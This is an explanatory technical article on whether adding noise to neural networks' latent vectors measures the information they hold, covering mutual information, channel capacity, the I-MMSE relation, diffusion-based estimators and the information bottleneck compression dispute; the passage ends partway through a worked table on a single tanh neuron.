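# Noise-robustness tests as a measure of the information in neural networks' latent vectors

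## What it means for a latent vector to hold information

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple fixed function (the activation function) and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Any such intermediate list is a latent vector, also called a hidden state or an activation vector, and the individual numbers in it are its coordinates. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and every layer computes one latent vector for each token. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 34 layers and latent vectors of 4,096 coordinates.

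Some language models now do latent reasoning, which means they feed their own latent vectors back as input instead of writing out intermediate steps in words. Nobody can simply read these steps, so it matters in practice how much information the vectors hold. One way to study them is a noise-robustness test, in which an experimenter adds increasing amounts of random noise to a latent vector and records how fast the network's performance falls. Some researchers treat the result as a measure of the information in the vector. Whether this is justified depends on what "information" means, and its exact mathematical definition gives rather odd results when applied to neural networks.

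### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Suppose a network receives a picture of a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square, each with probability ¼. Each picture contributes ¼ × 2 bits to the sum, so H(X) is 2 bits. This matches the two yes-or-no questions ("Is it red?" and "Is it a circle?") needed to identify the picture.

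Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a picture X and its latent vector T, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about the picture that remains for an observer who knows the vector. If the network gives each of the four pictures its own vector, no uncertainty remains and I(X;T) is 2 bits. If both red pictures produce one vector and both blue pictures another, the observer cannot tell circle from square, and I(X;T) is 1 bit. If all four pictures produce the same vector, I(X;T) is 0 bits.

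Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, list attractive properties of mutual information. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and reversible transformations of either variable don't change it. It also can't increase from one layer to the next, because each layer computes only from the previous layer's output. The invariance to reversible transformations causes a problem discussed below. For example, shrinking every coordinate of a vector a thousandfold is reversible, so it doesn't change I(X;T).

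### Three quantities under one name

The "information content" of a latent vector T can mean what T reveals about the whole input X, measured by I(X;T); what T reveals about a chosen property Y of the input, measured by I(Y;T); or what the rest of the network uses from T.

The four pictures show how far these can differ. Suppose the network gives each picture its own vector, and let Y be the colour. The vector then holds 2 bits about the picture and 1 bit about the colour. If the later layers only compute whether the shape is a circle and don't use the colour, an observer could still read the colour from the vector without error, but erasing it would not change the output.

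Some work on latent reasoning distinguishes between whether information is present in a latent vector and whether the model uses it. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) first measures how well latent vectors correspond to written-out reasoning steps, then manipulates the vectors to test whether the model's output changes predictably. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) uses the term "information content" more loosely, for the entropy of the latent vectors themselves. This entropy is defined without reference to any chosen property or to what later layers do with the vectors. It was consistently higher for correct reasoning than for incorrect reasoning, but that difference doesn't show what information the vectors held.

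### Why counting storage gives only a ceiling

The quickest way to measure a latent vector is to count the bits it occupies in memory. A vector in the Ministral model has 4,096 coordinates, which take up 65,536 bits in the common 16-bit format. The model's vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) entries, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), so the choice of one token conveys at most 17 bits. The vector therefore takes up nearly 3,900 times as many bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the 40,960 bits of a 2,560-coordinate vector with about 15 bits for a token and calls the roughly 2,700-fold difference a "bandwidth gap".

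The arithmetic is correct, but it gives an upper limit. To convey 65,536 bits, the network would have to produce every possible pattern of coordinates equally often, and whatever reads the vector would have to tell each pattern from its nearest neighbours. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) states similar conditions for its capacity formula, which counts only "effective" coordinates and distinguishable values and assumes that every combination can occur. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) likewise multiply the number of coordinates by the "reliable bits" in each, and they warn that latent vectors may also encode noise and spurious correlations. The number of reliable bits is hard to determine and can't be calculated from the vector's storage size. A vector of 4,096 coordinates needs only about 0.004 reliable bits in each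 to exceed the 17 bits of a token, so it is fairly safe to claim that vectors have the higher ceiling, but the claim that a particular vector holds thousands of bits would need separate evidence.

The input also limits how much information the vector can hold, because I(X;T) cannot exceed H(X). A vector computed from a single token holds at most 17 bits about that token, whatever the vector's size in memory. For this limit to reach 65,536 bits, the input would need more than 3,800 tokens, and rather more in practice, because real text is far more predictable than a random string of tokens.

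The theoretical capacity of tokens can also be a misleading guide to how much information a model can read from them. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) considers notes that a language model must read back to keep track of a task. The minimal state of the task was 110 to 281 bits, which would in principle fit into 7 to 17 tokens. In the experiments, however, the most compact wording that the model decoded reliably took about 20 tokens for a single component of that state.

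### Why exact mutual information does not describe the network

Most networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same latent vector. An ordinary language model is deterministic in this sense until it picks a token. Determinism is a problem for computing I(X;T) itself, which would be the natural remedy if storage is too crude.

Consider a network with a single neuron that computes T = tanh(wx), where w is its only weight and tanh is a common S-shaped activation function. Let x be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. With w = 1, the four outputs are about 0.762, 0.964, 0.995 and 0.999. With w = 0.001, they are about 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. I(X;T) is 2 bits in both cases, and for every other nonzero weight, because tanh is strictly monotone (a larger input always gives a larger output) and so never maps two inputs to the same output. The 2 bits reflect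 only the number of equally likely inputs and don't measure anything about the neuron.

The same is true of full-size networks. For a finite dataset of n distinct, equally likely inputs, a deterministic network with strictly monotone activations has I(X;T) = H(X) = log₂ n for almost all weights, meaning that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of being an exception. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a dataset of 4,096 inputs, for which the true value is 12 bits (about 8.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms) at every layer, both before and after training.

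For continuous inputs, I(X;T) is usually infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses the general definition of mutual information, which divides the range of each variable into finitely many cells, computes the mutual information between the cells, and takes the upper limit over all divisions. If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and T copies it, a thousand equal cells give about 10 bits, a million give about 20, and the value grows without limit as the cells shrink. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves a general version. It assumes that at least part of the input distribution has a continuous density, and that the activation function either has a strictly positive, continuous slope, as tanh does, or stretches and shrinks distances only within fixed bounds.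 I(X;T) is then infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. This holds even if a layer has fewer neurons than the input has coordinates, because the network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of the vector. ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative number, is a partial exception. It can map different inputs to the same vector, so I(X;T) may be finite, but it may then stay constant over whole ranges of weights and change only in jumps.

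Computers round numbers, so the mutual information between an input and its latent vector is finite in practice. For a finite dataset, rounding usually still leaves it close to a constant, the dataset's entropy. A dataset of a billion equally likely inputs has an entropy of about 30 bits, and a vector with 65,536 bits of storage has ample room to keep them all distinct.

Exact mutual information also does not capture robustness to small disturbances, which a noise test measures. Amjad and Geiger describe two one-neuron classifiers whose outputs have identical mutual information with the input and with the correct label. One neuron adds both input coordinates, which leaves the two classes close together. The other uses only the coordinate that better separates the classes, which leaves a wide gap between them. A small disturbance of the input can therefore push a point into the wrong class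 for the first neuron but not for the second.

So the number is informative about the network only if something limits precision or what a decoder can do. Amjad and Geiger discuss applying a decision rule to the vector, rounding it into coarse cells, or adding noise. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses rounding to convert the latent vectors of a small Llama model into strings of zeros and ones, whose entropy is then easy to compute. Adding noise makes the measured information depend on the weight w. In the example of the single neuron, Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves about 1.4 of the 2 bits when w = 1, and only about 0.01 bits when w = 0.001.

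How much it matters, however, depends on the 0.01, which the experimenter chooses. Rounding has the same weakness. Goldfeld and colleagues show estimates for a single network that change with the size of the cells and rise to the uninformative constant as the cells shrink. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) repeats this caution and adds that estimates from rounded vectors can track how tightly the vectors cluster in space instead of any loss of information. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) applies this geometric interpretation to networks with added noise.

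### The test and the disagreement about it

A noise-robustness test has four steps.

1. Choose the layer, or the step of latent reasoning, at which to disturb the vector.
2. Choose the noise. It is usually Gaussian and independent for each coordinate, and the experimenter either adds it to the vector or blends it with the vector.
3. Sweep the size of the noise upwards from zero.
4. Record the loss of performance at each size.

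The amount of noise that the network withstands before its performance falls by a stated amount is its noise tolerance.

*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) reports a noise-robustness test on a model trained with Coconut, a method for latent reasoning. The researchers wanted to find out whether the latent vectors contain necessary semantic information or merely serve as placeholders. They replaced each vector with a blend of r parts noise to 1 − r parts vector, and raised r from 0 to 1. They then measured the share of problems in GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems, that the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

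| Share of noise (r) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (%) | 39.20 | 38.67 | 34.80 | 20.32 | 15.62 | 12.59 |

Each step affects the result. The model's noise tolerance is just below r = 0.4 if it may lose at most a tenth of its original score, and between 0.6 and 0.8 if it may lose up to half. The measure of performance also matters. At r = 0.2 the score had barely changed, but the most frequent of the five answers had changed on almost a quarter of the problems. At r = 1 nothing of the original vectors remained, but the model still solved 12.59% of the problems, so at most the other 26.6 points of its original score can depend on what the vectors held. The result also varies by task. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that the same noise quickly ruined accuracy on GSM8k but left accuracy relatively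 stable on ProsQA, a set of more exploratory reasoning problems.

On one view, the information in a latent vector can be measured only if the network is noisy. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise inside the network, which makes I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and the latent vector T, finite and dependent on the weights.

Another view is that a latent vector holds whatever information a decoder can recover from it. Chen and colleagues train a probe, a small model that reads frozen latent vectors, to reconstruct the written reasoning steps, and they measure the information by how well the probe does this.

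The remaining position is that noise tests measure how sensitive a model's output is to changes in its latent vectors, not what information the vectors hold. In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), for example, noise strong enough to turn the latent vectors almost at right angles to their original direction changed the wording of most of the programs the model wrote, but the share of programs that worked stayed nearly the same.

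## How added noise can be converted into bits

Noise limits how precisely anyone can read a number. If a coordinate of a latent vector varies by a few units and noise shifts it by about a tenth of a unit, a reader can distinguish a few dozen values at most, however many decimal places the computer stores. Information theory converts this limit into an exact number of bits, which is the mathematical reason for using noise to measure information.

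### The capacity of a single coordinate

Let T be one coordinate with variance S, and let N be independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². A decoder sees only the sum T + N, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is S/σ². The mutual information between the coordinate and its noisy version is

I(T; T+N) = h(T+N) − h(N),

where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. A Gaussian variable with variance v has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πev), and no other variable with the same variance has more. The variances of independent variables add up, so T + N has variance S + σ². Therefore

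I(T; T+N) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe(S + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²) = ½ log₂(1 + SNR).

The two sides are equal if T is Gaussian. The right-hand side is the channel capacity C, the most bits per use that anyone can send reliably through this noise with a signal of variance S.

Suppose the noise has 0.2 times the standard deviation of the signal. The SNR is then 1/0.2² = 25, and C = ½ log₂(1 + 25), or about 2.35 bits per coordinate. A vector with 3,584 independent coordinates therefore has a capacity of about 8,400 bits. The same vector has a capacity of about 4,200 bits if the noise has 0.5 times the signal's standard deviation, and about 11,900 bits if it has 0.1 times. A capacity in bits therefore means little without the noise level.

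A noise-robustness test seems to supply that noise level by measuring how much noise the network tolerates. Suppose a network performs as well as before when the noise is 0.2 times the signal. The later layers then receive the vector through a channel with a capacity of 8,400 bits, so the task needs at most 8,400 bits from this vector. If the network tolerates noise as large as the signal, the limit falls to half a bit per coordinate, or 1,792 bits. Greater noise tolerance therefore lowers the limit on how much information the task needs, but doesn't show that the vector holds more. The vector may also hold information that the task doesn't need.

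The same conversion works for tests that blend r parts noise with 1 − r parts vector. If the noise and the vector have the same variance, the SNR is ((1 − r)/r)². The latent-reasoning model trained with Coconut lost hardly any of its GSM8k score at r = 0.2. If the variances were equal, the SNR was 16, so the model needed at most about 2.04 bits per coordinate to reach that score.

### Correlated coordinates and water-filling

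The coordinates of a real latent vector are rarely independent, and multiplying the capacity of one coordinate by their number then counts shared information more than once. The remedy is to use the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the variances along perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one direction is uncorrelated with variation along any other. For a Gaussian vector with equal, independent noise on every coordinate, a formula that appears in Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005), *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, reduces to

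I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/σ²).

Two independent coordinates of variance 1, each with noise of standard deviation 0.2, have eigenvalues of 1 and carry 4.70 bits in total. If their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the total falls to 3.70 bits. If one coordinate is an exact copy of the other, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the total is 2.84 bits. The copy still adds about half a bit because a decoder can average the two readings to reduce the noise. If all 3,584 coordinates were copies of a single number, the vector would carry about 8.2 bits, compared with about 8,400 if they were independent.

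This formula uses the variances that the trained network produces. Channel capacity assumes the best possible encoder, which could divide its total variance (its "power") among the directions in any proportion. The optimal division is called water-filling. Each direction is like a column whose floor is as high as its noise variance, and the available power is poured in like water until it settles at a common level. With noise variances of 1 and 4 and a total power of 5, the water settles at level 5, so the quieter direction gets 4 units of power and the noisier one gets 1. The capacity is 1.32 bits, compared with 1.25 bits for an even split. With a total power of 2, the water would not reach the higher floor, and the noisier direction would get no power.

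Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, used water-filling in a learned latent space to measure empowerment, which is how much an artificial agent can influence its future, when the agent sees only images. Their networks turned the current image into a latent vector z and a sequence of actions into a latent vector b. Training made the future latent state approximately equal to A(z)b, where the matrix A depends on the current state. The researchers assumed Gaussian noise of variance 1 in the future state and calculated the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes. For a simulated pendulum, the resulting map of empowerment resembled an earlier one based on the known equations of motion. An agent whose only reward was this capacity learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it.

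The capacity here describes the effect of actions, not the content of a latent vector. Its absolute value depends on the assumed noise. Training sets the scale of the latent space, and if every latent state became ten times as large while the assumed noise stayed the same, the SNR would rise a hundredfold with no change in the pendulum. Comparisons between states within one latent space can still be useful, and they are enough for a reward.

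### Why capacity is only a ceiling

Capacity depends on variances, but a vector can vary a lot and still take very few distinct values. Suppose a vector with 3,584 coordinates, each of variance 1, takes only 16 values. It holds at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits at any noise level, because I(T; T+N) cannot exceed the entropy of T. But multiplying the capacity of one coordinate by 3,584 gives 8,400 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The eigenvalue formula comes much closer because 16 points span at most 15 directions, but it can still give up to 94 bits.

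The error also occurs in a single coordinate. Let T be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the SNR is 4. A decoder that uses only the sign of the noisy value is wrong 2.3% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits. A decoder that also uses the distance from zero, which indicates how reliable the sign is, gets about 0.91 bits, according to the formula Guo and colleagues give for this case. The capacity formula gives 1.16 bits, more than the 1 bit the coordinate could hold without noise.

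| Noise standard deviation | SNR | Capacity formula (bits) | Actual information about ±1 (bits) | Information left in the sign alone (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 2.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the noise is strong, the capacity formula is nearly exact. Guo and colleagues show that mutual information at low SNR depends almost entirely on the signal's variance rather than the shape of its distribution. At high SNR the two columns diverge, because the formula grows without limit while the information in a finite set of values levels off at its entropy. The largest estimates of a vector's information content come from small noise, where the formula is least reliable unless something else is known about the distribution.

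### From a noise curve to mutual information

A sweep over many noise levels can in principle replace the ceiling with the actual mutual information. Suppose a decoder tries to recover T, with variance 1, from √γ·T + N, where N has variance 1 and γ is the SNR. The best decoder outputs the average of all possible values of T, weighted by their probability given what it has received. Its average squared error is the minimum mean squared error, or mmse(γ). Guo and colleagues proved that

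dI/dγ = ½ mmse(γ),

where I is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This is the I-MMSE relation. It holds for every signal distribution with finite variance, and an equivalent version holds for vectors. Adding up the changes from zero SNR gives I(γ) = ½ ∫₀^γ mmse(s) ds, so the mutual information is half the area under the error curve.

The proof removes the noise in tiny steps. Near zero SNR, the mutual information equals half the SNR times the variance of the signal, whatever the signal's distribution. Suppose a decoder has a noisy version of T and then receives a very slightly clearer one. The improvement is equivalent to adding one very weak channel, and the variance still unresolved is the decoder's current squared error. Each tiny increase in SNR therefore raises the mutual information by half the current squared error times that increase.

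The relation reproduces the results above. For a Gaussian coordinate, mmse(γ) = 1/(1 + γ), and half the area under this curve from 0 to γ is ½ ln(1 + γ), the capacity formula in nats. For the ±1 coordinate, the error shrinks exponentially as the SNR grows, so half the area levels off at ln 2 nats, which is 1 bit.

An experimenter can test only a limited number of noise levels, but the results still put limits on the information gained between them. *Information-Theoretic Proofs for Diffusion Sampling* (2025) uses the fact that the least possible error never rises as the SNR grows, so the errors at two neighbouring noise levels give a lower and an upper limit on the gain. For a Gaussian coordinate, the errors at SNRs of 1 and 4 are 0.5 and 0.2, which put the gain between 0.43 and 1.08 bits. Its true value is 0.66 bits. Testing more noise levels would narrow the range.

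The relation also extends to the network's input, X. A more general theorem by Guo and colleagues implies that if the latent vector T is a fixed function of X, the derivative of I(X; √γ·T + N) with respect to γ is half the best decoder's mean squared error in recovering T. Researchers need this mutual information when they add noise to the vectors of a deterministic network. Estimating it for networks that are noisy by design is a separate subject.

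However, extending the sweep to infinitely small noise brings back the problem with exact mutual information. Guo and colleagues show that half the total area then equals the entropy of the signal, which is the dataset's entropy if every input has its own latent vector. The tanh neuron from the previous section therefore has the same total for both weights, but with w = 0.001, most of the information appears only at much weaker noise than with w = 1.

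### Why task accuracy is not the required error

A noise-robustness test on a frozen network typically measures the share of correct answers, such as the share of GSM8k problems solved. It does not measure the squared error in recovering the latent vector, so it does not produce the curve that the I-MMSE relation requires. Two networks could recover their vectors equally well but use them for tasks of very different difficulty.

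The later layers are also not the best decoder of a noised vector. They were trained on clean vectors, whereas the best decoder changes with the noise level and relies more on typical values as the noise grows. Guo and colleagues note that the error of a worse decoder gives only an upper bound on mutual information. A decoder that uses the noisy reading of a Gaussian coordinate as its estimate has an average squared error of 1/γ, compared with 1/(1 + γ) for the best decoder. At an SNR of 0.25, these errors are 4 and 0.8. The area under the worse decoder's error curve over all SNRs is infinite, so the bound it gives is useless.

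A frozen network's accuracy could fall when noise is added because information is lost, but it could equally fall because the later layers do not work well on vectors unlike those in training. An experimenter would have to train a new decoder on noised vectors to separate these explanations.

### Estimators that train their own decoders

Diffusion models generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. They are a natural source of such decoders because they are trained to minimise the squared error in recovering clean data from noisy data at many noise levels. *ItDPDM* (2025) restates the I-MMSE relation for individual items of discrete data. In this form, half the area under the best decoder's error curve for an item x equals −ln P(x), the information in nats gained by observing x.

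In *MMG*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the relation to estimate the mutual information between data x and another variable y. They train a network to remove noise from x, and hide y in half of the training examples so that the network learns to work both with and without it. If y contains information about x, the error is lower when the network is given y. The mutual information is half the area between the error curves with and without y.

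Yu and colleagues' best variant succeeded on 39 of 40 artificial datasets with known mutual information, while MINDE, an earlier diffusion-based estimator, succeeded on 35. All the true values in this benchmark were below 2 nats. In harder tests with 10 to 15 nats, some variants of the method systematically underestimated the mutual information. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it is the difference between two errors and an imperfectly trained network can overstate both.

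A noise-robustness test adds noise to the latent vector itself, but the method can also measure a latent vector's content when the noise is elsewhere. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) uses "slots", latent vectors that ideally each describe one object in an image. A denoiser receives the slots and removes noise from a representation of the image. The gap between its errors with matching and mismatched slots serves as a practical substitute for the mutual information between the slots and the image.

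Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, study the noise levels at which information about a chosen feature appears. At each SNR, they take half the difference between the errors of a denoiser that is given the feature and one that isn't. They did this for the class of the object in a picture, then for its outline given the class, and finally for its edges given both, to avoid counting shared information twice. In raw pixels, information about the outline became available at stronger noise than information about the class. In RAE, a representation built on the features of a pretrained vision network, the order was reversed. Information about the class was concentrated around an SNR of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the outline and 0.17 for the edges. Fully trained models with 132 million and 842 million parameters gave the same three values.

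The amount of noise needed to erase a piece of information depends on how the representation encodes it. Someone who uses a noise test to compare two kinds of latent vector could therefore easily mistake a difference in encoding for a difference in content.

These estimators also have practical weaknesses. Pan and colleagues found that trained denoisers make too large an error when there is little noise, which can inflate the total or keep it from converging. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the reliable range and extrapolate the rest. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found that the diffusion-based method MINDE worked best with many dimensions and high mutual information, but it needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when it had too few. They considered it prohibitively hard to work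 directly with the pixels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 3,072 numbers each, so they compressed the pictures first. The latent vectors of language models are often at least as large, so their mutual information would probably be just as hard to estimate without compression.

### A noise law for biological data

The closest thing to a general formula for noise curves comes from biology. Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025), in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, studied 1,670 models of gene activity, images and protein sequences. They added noise to the measured data, not to the latent vectors. For gene activity, they did this by discarding a growing share of the RNA molecules counted in each cell. They trained or fine-tuned models on data at each noise level, then used a separate neural estimator to measure the mutual information between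 the latent vectors and a property withheld from training, such as the developmental stage of the embryo a cell came from.

Their formula treats the whole process as a Gaussian channel. The property Y is part of the cell's true state X = Y + U, where U is variation unrelated to the property, and the latent vector behaves like a noisy measurement of X with SNR η. Even a perfect measurement of X leaves some uncertainty about Y because of U, so the information levels off at a maximum, I_max. For a single Gaussian coordinate, the result in bits is

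I(η) = I_max − ½ log₂[(η/η̄ + 1) / (η/η̄ + 2^(−2·I_max))].

The parameter η̄ is the SNR above which better measurements can add at most half a bit. If I_max is 2 bits, the latent vector holds about 1.54 bits at η = η̄ and exactly 1 bit at a quarter of that SNR. A model with a low η̄ tolerates a lot of noise.

The formula fitted 193 noise curves closely, with an average R² of 0.979 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is good evidence that the curves have a common shape, but weaker evidence that the models work like Gaussian channels. A formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of smooth decline. Gowri and colleagues call it an open question why a formula that is exact for one Gaussian coordinate fits such high-dimensional data.

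The fitted parameters also distinguish noise tolerance from information content. Geneformer, a language-model-like network for gene activity, was the most noise-tolerant model overall. In all four tasks, it came within half a bit of its maximum with fewer than 1,000 counted molecules per cell. But its maximum was 0.4 to 1.4 bits lower than that of scVI, a model that compresses gene activity into a short latent vector. If Gowri and colleagues had ranked the two models by noise tolerance alone, they would have put Geneformer above scVI despite its lower information content.

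## Noisy networks and the dispute over compression

The best-known attempt to define the information in hidden layers by adding noise grew out of a claim that training makes these layers discard information about the input. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good latent vector T keeps what the input X reveals about the correct answer Y and discards the rest, so I(T;Y) is high and I(X;T) is low. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary training produces such vectors without explicit pressure to do so. In their experiments, the layers first gained information about the answer, then lost information about the input over a much longer period. They called this loss compression and believed it was largely why networks don't overfit, meaning do well on their training examples but badly on new ones.

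This cannot be literally true of the network they studied. It was deterministic and used tanh, so I(X;T) was constant throughout training. The dispute is about what they measured instead.

### Compression in binned activations

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons and sorted 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. They divided the range of tanh, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with the bin it fell into. Each pattern always produces the same binned vector, so the information that vector holds about the input equals its entropy, which is at most 12 bits for 4,096 patterns.

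They trained the network from 50 random starting points and plotted each layer's information about the input, I(X;T), against its information about the label, I(T;Y), a graph known as the information plane. Information about the label rose during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), and information about the input then fell for most of the remaining 9,000 or so.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each change to the weights from a small random sample of the data. Early in training these changes mostly pointed the same way, but after about 350 epochs the random differences between samples dominated. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the weights then wander at random, within limits set by the training error, and that this erases irrelevant detail. When they trained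 on only 5% of the patterns, however, the compression phase also removed information about the correct label, which fits poorly with the idea that compression protects against overfitting.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original result and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The binned information about the input then rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They traced the difference to saturation. As the weights grow, tanh pushes most outputs close to −1 or 1, so they fall into the two end bins. In a model with one tanh neuron and a Gaussian input, the binned information first rises with the weight and then falls to about 1 bit, because the output is almost always in one of the two end bins, with equal probability. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins as the weights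 grow.

The result also depended on where the bin borders were. Saxe and colleagues took a tanh network that showed compression and spaced the borders evenly in the input to tanh instead of its output, which makes the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1. Compression disappeared from most layers. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the last and smallest layers lost information, near the end of training, when tanh was so saturated that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number.

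Saxe and colleagues' experiments also contradicted the claims that randomness in the weight changes causes compression and that compression reduces overfitting. They removed this randomness by training tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step, and found similar compression. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data showed compression but still overfitted. Linear networks, which have no activation function, showed no compression whether they overfitted badly or hardly at all.

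There was still evidence for a narrower form of compression. In a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, a linear network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, even though its total information about the input increased. This loss happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

### Building the noise into the network

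Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a version of I(X;T) whose true value could change during training. In their noisy networks, each hidden layer computes T = S + N. S is the layer's usual output, computed from the previous layer's noisy vector, and N is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each neuron. The output layer receives no noise. The weights adapt to the noise because it is present during training.

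We can learn about ordinary networks from such a network only if the noise does not change it much. Goldfeld and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network (one that applies the same filters across the whole image). They trained eight networks at each noise level and counted the errors on 10,000 images.

| Training noise (σ) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
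|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 50 | 50 | 51 | 86 | about 2,200 |

At low noise levels, the latent vectors also pointed in similar directions to those of the noiseless network. But according to the paper's appendix, the researchers switched the noise off when they tested these networks. The counts therefore show how training with noise affects the resulting network, but they are not a noise-robustness test because they do not show how well it classifies digits while noise is disturbing its vectors.

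### Estimating the information

I(X;T) has no exact formula in a network of several layers, even when the noise is known. Goldfeld and colleagues developed the sample-propagation estimator, which uses the identity I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h is differential entropy.

1. Feed many inputs through the network and record S, the layer's output before its own noise. Place a Gaussian bell curve of width σ on each recorded point. The average of these curves approximates the distribution of T.
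2. Feed one input through many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and build an average curve from the recorded points in the same way. Repeat this for every input.
3. Compute the entropy of each average curve by drawing random samples from it.
4. Subtract the mean entropy for single inputs from the entropy for all inputs together.

This works better than a general-purpose estimator because the shape of the noise is known and only the positions of its centres need to be sampled. For a layer of d neurons with outputs between −1 and 1, and n samples, the expected error in nats is at most

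[8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n),

where the constant c does not depend on d or n. The term cᵈ grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This is not a flaw of the particular method, because Goldfeld and colleagues cite a proof that every good estimator needs exponentially many samples in the worst case.

The bound was already impractical for the small network with the 4,096 patterns. Guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits) would have required 4 billion samples. The researchers used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the estimate. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, using a thousandth as many loosens it about 32 times, to more than 36 bits. The true value cannot exceed 12 bits, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that sample size, and confidence in the curves depends on the stability check. The check is reasonable,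 but according to the paper's appendix, consistent estimates can still be far from the true value.

For large latent vectors, the method is infeasible without further assumptions. Goldfeld and colleagues calculate that, with noise of about 0.1, the estimator needs at least 2^(0.99d) samples to avoid a noticeable bias in the worst case, where d is the number of coordinates. That is about 6 × 10²⁹ samples for 100 neurons, and a number with more than 1,200 digits for the 4,096 coordinates of the Ministral model's vectors. Real latent vectors may be much easier than the worst case, but assuming so requires evidence.

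### Counting the clusters that noise leaves distinct

Goldfeld and colleagues interpret I(X;T) as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that an observer can tell apart at the given noise level. They illustrate this with one neuron, T = tanh(wx + b) + N, and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The neuron has to separate 3 from the other inputs. Training increases the weight w from zero and keeps the bias b near −2.3w, which places the steep part of tanh between 1 and 3.

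The table shows the four outputs before noise at several weights, and the resulting information at two noise levels. Goldfeld and colleagues used σ = 0.01 for their main example and also plotted other levels. The value σ = 0.5 here is an illustration.

| Weight w | Outputs for inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 | I(X;T) at σ = 0.01 (bits) | I(X;T) at σ = 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
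| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

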